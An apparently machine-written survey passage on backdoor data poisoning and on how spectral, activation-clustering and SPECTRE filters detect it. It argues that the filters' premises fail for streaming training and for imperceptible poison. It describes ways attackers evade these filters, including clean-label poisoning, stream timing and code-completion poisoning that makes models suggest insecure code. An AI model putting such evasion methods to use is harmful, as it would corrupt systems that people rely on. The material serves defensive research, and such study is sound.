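# Why spectral and clustering filters struggle with imperceptible data poisoning in a stream

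## Data poisoning in a fixed dataset and in a stream

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because developers rarely produce all their training data themselves. They gather it from websites, users, sensors and outside contributors, and some of these sources may be dishonest. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade, and according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), their work now ranges from classical machine learning to large language models.

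One defence against data poisoning is to filter the training data. Two well-known filters, the spectral filter and activation clustering, compute statistics over a complete dataset and remove the examples that look unusual. But many models now learn from a stream, which is training data that arrives in order and updates the model as it arrives. An attacker can add poison to a stream gradually, while the clean data is also changing.

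### What the attacker wants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. In an early case from 2008, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them flagged more legitimate mail as spam. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance, without changing its answers on others. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour, the backdoor, that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. A backdoor is more flexible than targeted poisoning because it works on any input that contains the trigger, but the attacker must be able to tamper with inputs after training as well as before.

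Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced the spectral filter in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one example, they added a grey pixel near the bottom right of some pictures of planes, where it could pass for a bit of cloud, and labelled the pictures "bird". With as few as 250 such images in the training data, the trained networks still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a network trained on clean data. The attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger (here, the grey pixel) that the model classifies as the attacker wants, was close to 90%.

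A backdoor trigger also works on physical objects. *BadNets* (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on images with a yellow square as the trigger. The detector then labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

Developers usually notice availability poisoning because it lowers accuracy, which they monitor. They don't usually notice a backdoor this way. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary test data contains no trigger, so the backdoor stays dormant throughout testing. That is the main reason for examining the training examples themselves. A person who looked at the 250 planes would notice the wrong labels, but nobody looks at 50,000 images one by one, and some attackers don't need wrong labels. In NIST's example of malware detection, attackers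 can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures then supply the labels. Such clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned data.

### Representations and the direction of greatest variance

Both filters work on representations rather than raw images. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The input's representation is the list, or vector, that a late layer produces. Inputs that the network treats as similar tend to get similar vectors. When Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

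Suppose the late layer produced only two numbers for each image. Each image labeled "bird" could then be plotted as a dot, and the dots would form a cloud. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the dots from their mean, measured along that direction. The covariance of the two numbers measures how much they rise and fall together. If they rise and fall together closely, the cloud is a tilted ellipse, and its long axis is the direction of greatest variance.

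The same idea carries over to hundreds of dimensions. For representations r₁, …, rₙ with mean μ, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − μ)(rᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the variance of each number, and the other entries hold the covariance of each pair. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv, and the direction of greatest variance is the v that maximizes this value.

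Suppose that 95 of 100 dots on the sheet of paper are clean and form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, while the other five are poisoned and form a cloud of the same shape ten units to the right. The poisoned dots add 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the horizontal variance, which becomes 5.75, while the vertical variance stays at 1. The direction of greatest variance then points at the poison, and the five poisoned dots lie far out on one side along it. If the poisoned cloud is only one unit away, it adds less than 0.05 to the variance. With only 100 dots, chance alone moves the variance by more than that, so the direction of greatest variance could point anywhere. The spectral filter depends on a separation something like the one in the first case, and so does activation clustering, which looks for two separate clumps.

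### What a fixed dataset gives the defender

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain that an attacker can poison a fixed dataset only before training starts. The trainer then feeds the data to the model in random order, and the attacker cannot intervene again.

The defender, by contrast, can take as long as necessary. In the procedure of Tran and colleagues, the defender trains a network on the full dataset, including the poison, and computes the representations of all the examples with a given label. The defender then deletes the suspicious examples and trains a new network on the rest. The first network may well contain a backdoor, but this hardly matters because the defender needs it only to find the poison. An error wastes some computing time and perhaps some good data.

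### What changes in a stream

In a stream the model is always in the middle of training. The basic recipe is online gradient descent, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ).

Here θₜ is the model's parameters at step t, xₜ is the newest example, and yₜ is its label. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that example, the gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the update. Each time an example arrives, the model's parameters change slightly to reduce the loss on it. Larger systems update on a batch of examples at a time.

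Order now matters. Adding up all the steps gives

θ_T = θ₀ − η Σₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ),

and every gradient in the sum depends on the model that the earlier examples produced. An attacker can exploit this by choosing where in the stream to strike. In experiments on linear classifiers, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found that attackers who took the order into account did significantly more damage than attackers who ignored it. Learners whose learning rate shrank quickly were the more vulnerable ones.

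The same dependence makes poison harder to remove. A poisoned example shifts the model at which every later gradient is computed, so subtracting the example's own term from the sum does not undo its effect. To remove it properly, the defender has to return to a copy of the model saved before the poison arrived and replay everything since except the poison.

The defender also sees only past examples, and usually a filter can examine only a window, a limited run of recent examples, at once. An operator can lengthen the window to some extent by storing older data, but a model that updates as each example arrives will already have learned from an example by the time a slow inspection reaches it.

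The kind of data that honest sources produce also changes over time, as new products appear and slang and malware evolve. This is called distribution shift. A filter in a stream compares new examples with a baseline, meaning a mean, covariance or threshold estimated from earlier data. An unfamiliar example may be poison, or it may reflect a change in the honest data. Wang and Chaudhuri set this difficulty aside by assuming that every clean example comes independently from one unchanging distribution. This simplification is reasonable for studying attacks, but it makes any filter's task easier.

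### Semi-online and fully-online attackers

The danger depends on what the attacker knows and when they know it. Wang and Chaudhuri introduced the terms semi-online and fully-online for two attackers who both know the entire stream and differ only in their aim. Later definitions by Wang and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply and are closer to practice.

Under those definitions, a semi-online attacker knows the whole clean stream in advance, can insert up to K examples at any position, and cares only about the final model θ_T. This attacker is very strong, and is useful mainly as a worst case for proofs. A fully-online attacker knows only what has arrived so far and can insert poison only at positions fixed beforehand, like someone who controls one data source among many. This attacker tries to keep the model bad throughout by maximizing the sum of ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ) over the steps when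 a clean example arrives.

Both attackers know the learning algorithm and the filter. The filter is a "feasible set" of acceptable examples. The learner updates the model with each arriving example that falls inside the set and discards the rest. By contrast, offline filters compare all the examples of a class with one another before deciding on any of them.

The attacker's ignorance of future data may protect the learner less than one would hope. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied an attacker who can alter only the current item and does not know the future items or the distribution they come from. They treated the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model step by step, and the attacks were still near-optimal in their experiments.

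None of these papers is chiefly about backdoors. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a stream would probably know what the fully-online attacker knows and have a looser deadline, since the model has to respond to the trigger only when the attacker uses it. That attacker may also see the current model and adapt the next batch of poison to it, which Pang and colleagues regard as a central difference from the offline case.

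The poison rate, the share of examples that are poisoned, means little for a stream unless the window it covers is stated. Even in a fixed dataset, the rate depends on the denominator. The 250 planes are about 5% of the images labeled "bird" but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. In one of the streams Pang and colleagues simulated, the model trained on clean data for 40 passes and then on only poisoned data for two. The poison rate was 100% in each batch of the last two passes and about 4.8% over all 42 passes.

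### Systems that learn from streams

Recommenders are the clearest deployed case of training on a stream. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the music streaming service Yandex Music tested on live traffic from its smart speakers. A processing system groups plays, skips and likes into sessions, waiting at least 15 minutes before it closes one. The sessions become training samples for updating the model, and new weights go out to the servers every 10 minutes. The median delay between a listener's action and the serving of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes.

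Filters on incoming sessions remove suspected fraud and bot activity, very short listening histories, and traffic from models under test. Yandex also keeps a year of listening logs and trains a second, larger model on them, so a defender there could examine a year of past data. But the streaming model gets new weights every 10 minutes, so a filter that ran once a day would be up to 144 versions behind it.

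Other companies work in a similar way. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the usual industrial pattern as batch training followed by training on the continuous flow of new user interactions. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, continually updates its recommender for live-stream advertising from request logs and user feedback, and *TAGR* (2026) puts the audience at more than 400 million people a day. The advertising system in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) sends its updated parameters to the servers in real time.

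Feedback from users now trains coding assistants too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into a training signal and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor first runs each version through a suite of evaluations, which should catch a model that has become generally worse, but a backdoor could pass if no task in the suite contained the trigger. The offline filters are designed to examine one class at a time, but neither Composer nor the music recommender sorts its inputs into a handful of classes.

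Security tools have a more direct problem, since the people they are meant to catch supply some of their training data. Spam filters and malware detectors must keep learning because spam and malware keep changing. NIST describes a similar case in factories and power plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation to keep up with gradual drift in the equipment. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss a later attack.

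Federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without handing over their data, changes what the defender can see at all. In each round the server sends the current model θₜ to a selected group of devices Iₜ, each device n computes an update Gₜⁿ from its own data, and the server combines them:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β Σₙ Gₜⁿ, summed over the devices in Iₜ,

with β as the learning rate. Any dishonest device in the group thus receives the current model as a matter of course. The server gets only the updates, which, as Pang and colleagues note, mean nothing to a human monitor and are harder to check for anomalies than images. It has no training examples to filter.

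Which of the things that the offline filters rely on does a stream take away?

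## How spectral and clustering filters find poison

Spectral and clustering filters look for differences in how a network represents images with the same label. A network with a backdoor classifies a real bird as a bird because of its wings and beak, but a poisoned plane as a bird because of the trigger. Since the network relies on different features in each case, its representations of the two images should differ too.

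### The spectral filter

The procedure of Tran and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including whatever poison it contains.
2. Take the n examples with one label and compute their representations r₁, …, rₙ.
3. Subtract their mean μ from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector of M, a vector v of length 1 that points in the direction of greatest variance.
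5. Give each example an outlier score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − μ)·v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks the class could contain.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The scores are squared distances because v and −v describe the same direction, and the poison could lie at either end. The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that happen to score highly.

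The procedure removes images from every class without checking whether the class contains poison. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned images deletes 375 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in total. If the attacker did use 250, at least 3,500 of the deleted images are clean. Losing them hardly affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, the retrained networks classified between 92.2% and 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

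### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a lemma about when the direction v separates the poison. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poison. Let μ_c and μ_p be the mean representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

When it holds, there is a cut-off distance t from the mean of the whole class, measured along v, such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond t and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

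The proof has two steps. The first is to show that v points roughly from the clean examples towards the poison. Write Δ for the difference μ_c − μ_p, and C_c and C_p for the covariances of the two groups. The covariance of the whole class is then

C = (1 − ε)C_c + εC_p + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is the extra variance that comes from having two groups with different means. It is the 4.75 in the earlier example of 100 dots on a sheet of paper. The variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and since v has the greatest variance of all, the variance along v is at least as large. The scatter inside the two groups can account for no more than σ² of it. The rest has to come from the gap between the means, which gives

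(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

If the condition of the lemma holds and ε is below one half, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖². The two means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality. In any distribution, at most 1/k² of the points lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. Setting k = 1/√ε makes that fraction ε. So at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from the group's mean, and a gap of 2σ/√ε between the two means is just wide enough to fit a cut-off between the groups.

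The lemma requires a distance of √(6/0.05) σ, or about 11σ, when 5% of the class is poisoned. When 0.5% is poisoned, which is 25 images in a CIFAR-10 class, the required distance is about three times as large, at about 35σ.

Meeting this condition is sufficient for the filter to work, but the filter often works without it. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to one example in 20 to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, because it has to cover distributions with very long tails. In a bell curve, fewer than one in 100,000 lie that far out. The five poisoned dots on the sheet of paper were only ten standard deviations away, so they narrowly miss the condition, but the spectral filter would almost certainly catch all of them.

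The lemma's guarantee is also weaker than it seems. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, it allows more than 200 clean images to lie beyond the cut-off. If those had the highest scores, the 375 deletions would remove only a little more than half of the poison. The lemma describes whole distributions, and a version for finite samples needs a larger gap, with a constant of 10 instead of 6, and enough examples for the number of dimensions.

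### What the spectral filter did on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues' main results cover eight attacks, each with 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. The triggers were small shapes (a pixel, an X or an L) that varied in colour and position. The filter removed every poisoned image in four of the attacks and left 7, 10, 24 and 57 in the other four. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison.

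Even for the attack where 57 poisoned images survived the filter, the success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A filter can miss more than a fifth of the poison and still work, because the second network is trained from scratch and too few poisoned images remain for it to learn the backdoor.

The results also depended on how well the first network had learned the backdoor. Filtering missed some of the poison in four attacks, all of which had success rates below 90% beforehand. It removed all the poison in the other four, which had success rates above 97%.

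The singular values of the representations measure their spread along successive directions and show what the filter detects. For clean birds, the largest was 1,194 and the second 1,116, so no direction stood out much. Adding the poisoned planes raised the largest to 1,613 but the second only to 1,207. In a similar experiment with poisoned cars among the cats, the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884. When Tran and colleagues compared the lengths of the representations instead, the poisoned and clean images overlapped substantially, so this cruder statistic would have missed much of the difference.

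A varied class could hide the poison, because the filter works only if the gap between clean and poisoned examples is large compared with the scatter within each group. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and labelled some poisoned cars as pets. The filter removed all the poisoned cars at poison rates of both 5% and 10%. The network had evidently learned representations in which cats and dogs were closer to each other than to cars with a trigger.

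### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start the same way in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the outputs of its last hidden layer, and handles one class at a time. The defender then looks for two groups in each class's outputs instead of a single direction.

Chen and colleagues first reduced each vector to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions, where the nearest and farthest points are almost equally far away. They used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another. Reducing the vectors to six or fourteen numbers gave roughly the same results.

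The defender then applies 2-means clustering, which places two centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for deciding this.

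The test that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes usually split into two clusters of similar size, and the most uneven split was 70/30. A class with 15% poison split 85/15 in nearly every case. If the defender believes an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class, a cluster smaller than that share is suspect. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, about the same as the most uneven clean classes.

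The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each point, it compares the average distance to the other points in its own cluster with the average distance to the points in the other cluster. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means the boundary is arbitrary. Clean classes scored 0.11 or lower and most poisoned classes scored 0.15 or higher, so Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. But the poisoned warning signs scored 0.09, the same as the clean ones.

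The third test is more reliable but slower, because it requires an additional training run for each cluster the defender wants to check. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. Most clean examples should keep their original label, while most poisoned examples should get the label of the class they came from, since the new network has never learned the trigger. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In their experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

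In the original experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in a corner, and each poisoned digit had the label of the next digit up. With 10% poison in each class, clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean, and results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. It made no mistakes on stop signs with a Post-it note as the trigger or on film reviews with a made-up signature at the end.

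Chen and colleagues also tested whether mixed classes would confuse the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. They suggest this happens because a network must distinguish a 4 from a 7 to classify clean images correctly, and a 4 with a trigger still looks like a 4. The network doesn't have to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label, so its representations don't have to separate them.

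These tests used a lot of poison, though. The lowest rate was 10% of a class, twice the rate in the CIFAR-10 attacks above. A lower rate wasn't easy to test on the traffic signs, because the network didn't learn the backdoor at 10% or less.

### SPECTRE and poison in a quiet direction

One weakness of the spectral filter is that the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose the clean dots on the sheet of paper now have a horizontal variance of 100 and a vertical variance of 1, and the five poisoned dots are ten units above them instead of to the right. The poison raises the vertical variance from 1 to 5.75, but the horizontal variance is still 100, so v is horizontal. Along v the poisoned dots look like all the others, and the filter deletes dots from the left and right ends of the cloud.

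The same problem appears in the lemma because σ² must bound the variance in every direction, including those unrelated to the poison. In the stretched cloud σ is 10, so the required distance grows from 11 units to about 110.

SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, corrects for the natural shape of the clean class before it looks for poison. The correction is called whitening. It rescales the data so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and turns each representation r into

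Σ̂^(−1/2)(r − μ̂),

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean mean and covariance. In the stretched cloud, whitening shrinks the horizontal variance from 100 to 1 and leaves the vertical variance at 5.75. The direction of greatest variance is now vertical, and the five dots stand out.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and the covariance of the whole class includes the poison. Rescaling by that covariance would shrink the vertical variance of 5.75 to 1 along with the horizontal variance, and the signal would vanish. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of bad examples cannot move very far. The algorithm assumes that the clean examples roughly follow a bell curve in many dimensions. It looks for places where the data are more spread out than such a curve allows, discards the examples responsible, and repeats until the remaining data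 fit.

The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows at least with the square of the number of dimensions. A representation with 4,096 dimensions would require nearly 17 million examples from a class that has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to a much smaller number of directions, those with the greatest variance, which works only if the direction of the poison is among them.

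The last step is to score the whitened examples. Here SPECTRE borrows a method from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. The spectral filter scores an example along one direction, which fails if an attacker uses several kinds of poison that lie in different directions. Scoring by distance from the mean in all directions at once avoids this, but it buries a weak signal in the noise of the directions without poison. The quantum entropy score is a compromise. If vⱼ are the principal directions of the data and λⱼ the variances along them, the score of an example x is

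τ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ ((x − μ)·vⱼ)², with weights wⱼ proportional to exp(αλⱼ).

When α is 0, all directions count equally and the score depends only on distance from the mean. As α grows, the weight shifts to the direction of greatest variance, and the score approaches the spectral filter's score. Dong and colleagues found that values in between did better than either extreme. SPECTRE uses α = 4 and then, like the spectral filter, deletes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples.

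The experiments that introduced SPECTRE compared all three filters on truck images with a one-pixel trigger and the label "deer". With 500 poisoned images, the spectral filter removed 471 of them. With 250, it removed only 103, far fewer than in any of the eight attacks above. With 125, it removed none, although the attack still succeeded 63% of the time. At the same three poison levels, activation clustering removed 375, 54 and 11 poisoned images, even with outside help in choosing the more heavily poisoned cluster, and SPECTRE removed 500, 249 and 122.

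Whitening accounts for much of the improvement. Filtering by the entropy score alone removed only 2 of 250 images poisoned with a trigger of faint stripes. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised this to 105, and with the robust covariance to 248.

SPECTRE had no theoretical support at first. Wang, Hayase and colleagues later proved in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022) that, under simplified conditions, a defence built on SPECTRE prevents a network from learning a backdoor. They also found that SPECTRE alone eventually fails when training never stops.

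SPECTRE has also failed in some offline tests. For certain pairs of labels, it removed at most one of 125 poisoned images when the attacker divided them among three triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes another failure, on datasets compressed into a small number of synthetic images. SPECTRE could not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones on CIFAR-10, and its results varied across datasets.

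### Traffic signs and code

The original tests favoured the filters by using balanced classes and one attack at a time. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) changed both conditions in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They tuned several defences on CIFAR-10 and applied them without adjustment to GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes of unequal size. They tested each attack alone, then all of them together in the same dataset. The spectral filter always deleted the top 15% of each class, and activation clustering used the silhouette test. The table gives the average attack success rate after retraining.

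| Dataset and attacks | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | 79.2% | 66.3% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks together | 81.1% | 83.2% | 46.4% |
| GTSRB, one attack at a time | 74.4% | 59.5% | 50.9% |
| GTSRB, six attacks together | 89.2% | 88.8% | 80.8% |

The averages combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures. On GTSRB, the spectral filter reduced the success rate of a small checkerboard patch from 90.4% to 0.6%, but it reduced that of a faint noise pattern covering the whole image only from 98.5% to 97.0%.

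Part of the trouble may be that the filter always deletes 15% of a class. In most of the attacks, the poison made up about 1% of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 images added to a class of 5,000, which is below 15%. With 43 classes, an average class holds only 2.3% of the data, so the same amount of poison would make up about 30% of the class. A filter that deletes 15% cannot remove all the poison, however good its scores are. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the filter stopped the checkerboard attack, which used twice as much poison.

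The filter stopped the checkerboard patch when it was the only attack, but the patch succeeded 91.9% of the time when the other five attacks were present. This effect is harder to explain, because each attack had its own target label and the filter handles each label separately, so the number of attacks should matter little. The reason may be that all the attacks share one network, whose representations have to accommodate every trigger at once.

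Program code is even further from the setting the filters were built for. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned models that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer, so that the models would recommend insecure options such as an outdated encryption mode. One model was based on GPT-2, an early language model, and the other was Pythia, a smaller system that Microsoft had used in its code editor. Schuster and colleagues let the defender use the attacker's own poisoned files to set up the filters, which was a large advantage.

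Both filters still did badly. Activation clustering flagged between 34% and 88% of the clean files as poison, and the spectral filter flagged between 18% and 90%. In one case the spectral filter flagged 80% of the poisoned files and 83% of the clean ones, which is no better than picking files at random. At its best, it flagged all of the poisoned files and 18% of the clean ones. A developer might accept that loss once, but it is a large part of a training corpus to discard over a single suspected attack.

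Code differs from the image datasets in two ways that probably matter. It isn't divided into classes of a few thousand similar examples, so the filter has to compare files that have little in common. The trigger is also an ordinary line of code that appears in clean files, unlike the marks added to images.

Researchers still use the spectral filter as a standard test for new attacks. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) applied it to networks designed for quantum computers. On MNIST, three older attacks had outlier scores between 0.17 and 0.29, compared with 0.12 for clean data. A new attack with a trigger that changes from one input to the next scored 0.10. A filter that deletes the images with the highest scores would tend to delete clean images before those poisoned by the new attack.

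### What the filters take for granted

Taken together, the procedures and their results rest on six premises:

1. The defender has a complete sample. The filters compute the mean, the direction v and the clusters from all the examples of a class together. Dong and colleagues point out why this can be essential. An outlier may look perfectly ordinary by itself, with a typical length and typical neighbours, and only the combined effect of many such outliers on the mean and covariance gives them away.

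2. The defender knows an upper bound on the poison rate. The spectral filter and SPECTRE use it to decide how much to delete, and the size test in activation clustering uses it to decide which clusters are too small. If the bound is too low, some poison stays in the data even when every score is right. If it is too high, the defender throws away clean examples.

3. A model has already trained on the poison. The raw data don't separate well enough. When Chen and colleagues clustered the MNIST images themselves instead of their representations, accuracy at 10% poison fell from nearly 100% to 59%.

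4. The poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups in representation space. Researchers call this assumption latent separability. For the spectral filter the groups have to differ along the direction of greatest variance, and for SPECTRE they have to differ along some direction that survives the reduction in dimensions.

5. The clean examples of a class are fairly uniform, and they stay that way. The merged classes of pets and digits show that the filters can tolerate some variety. In those tests, however, the network had trained on all the varieties together, under one label, before the filter examined them.

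6. The defender is free to delete examples and retrain. The model that learned the poison never goes into use. Chen and colleagues also tried a quicker repair, in which they gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued training the same network. It took 14 passes through the relabelled examples instead of 80 through the full dataset, but the defender still has to find the poison before anyone relies on the model.

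## What it means for poison to be imperceptible

Both filters depend on latent separability, so an attacker has most reason to break this premise. Attack papers often describe their poison as stealthy or imperceptible, but the meaning varies. In some papers, it means that a person looking at the training examples would notice nothing wrong. In others, it means that the representations of poisoned and clean examples overlap, or that the model's accuracy and loss look normal. Poison can be imperceptible in one of these senses without being imperceptible in the others.

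### Poison that a person would overlook

Researchers usually measure how visible the poisoning is by how far the image's pixels differ from the original. A common rule allows each pixel to change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other triggers are inconspicuous because they look like part of the scene. Besides the grey pixel on the planes, Tran and colleagues used a brown pixel in the middle of some cars, where it could pass for dirt.

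These pixels were hard to see, but when a class contained 500 poisoned images, the spectral filter left at most seven of them in any of the eight main attacks. The size of the change to an image is a poor guide to the size of the change to its representation. To classify a plane as a bird because of one pixel, a network must amplify that pixel's effect until it outweighs the wings, the tail and the sky.

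Someone who misses a backdoor trigger, such as a changed pixel, might still notice a wrong label. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes attacks by whether they change labels. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to images from other classes and relabels them as the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to output. A clean-label attack adds the trigger to images already in the target class and leaves their labels alone.

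In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) measured how easily wrong labels expose poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and computed its loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random selection of 300 would include fewer than one on average.

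Correct labels remove this clue, but they also make the network less likely to learn the trigger, because it can classify a picture labeled "bird" by the bird's wings and beak. When Turner and colleagues ran an ordinary attack using only correctly labeled images, it failed. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They solved this by slightly altering the poisoned images so that they were harder for a network to classify but still looked like birds to a person. The network then relied more on the trigger.

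Clean-label poisoning appeared earlier in targeted attacks, which need no trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single poisoned training image could change the classification of one chosen test image when the victim was adapting a pretrained network. The attack took about 50 poisoned images when the victim trained the whole network.

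In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) made small changes to correctly labelled images, within the limit of 16 steps per pixel, that taught the network to respond to a trigger patch that never appeared in the training data. With 500 such images in CIFAR-10, 1% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%. A person inspecting the data would find neither a trigger nor a wrong label. Even so, the spectral filter reduced the success rate to about 37%. Activation clustering reduced it to about 15%, but the retrained network classified only 72% of ordinary images correctly.

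The filters did worse in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tested clean-label attacks on spiking neural networks. These networks process brief events rather than still images. The paper covers six combinations of network and dataset and mentions only one positive detection. The poison's scarcity can't fully explain this, because one test had 592 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones.

### Visibility and separation

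*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) compared ten attacks on four image datasets. The attack with the least visible changes, BppAttack, slightly coarsens the colours of an image. When it poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, the poisoned and clean images of the target class had a silhouette score of 0.50. An ordinary visible patch scored 0.51, so the two kinds of poison were about equally easy to separate from clean images. The paper also ranked the attacks by visibility and by separation. The average correlation between the rankings was −0.09, so an attack's visibility barely predicts how well its poison separates.

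Invisible triggers may even make separation easier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, note that some invisible triggers stand out more in the representations than visible ones. They suggest that a trigger that changes few pixels has to act through more influential features to work. This conjecture fits the one-pixel attacks.

Conversely, the filters can miss a visible trigger. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), Tamang placed a white square in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that poison made up half of the target class. The backdoor worked 97% of the time. Activation clustering flagged no images, and the spectral filter scored a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. When Tamang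 used 500 poisoned images instead, clustering caught 92% of them, and the spectral filter scored the poisoned image higher 93% of the time.

Tamang's version of activation clustering flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class, which probably explains why it flagged nothing. Tamang had no explanation for the spectral failure, but the definition of the outlier score suggests one. If half of a class is poison, the class mean lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so their squared distances from it are equal. The groups may have been perfectly separate even though the filter couldn't identify the poisoned one, so this failure isn't evidence against latent separability.

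### An attack on latent separability

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of the premise. It examines whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data, and not the training itself, can make the two groups overlap. In its main experiments on CIFAR-10, each attack placed 150 poisoned images in the target class, which is 0.3% of the dataset and about 3% of the class. The images were mislabelled in every attack except the clean-label one.

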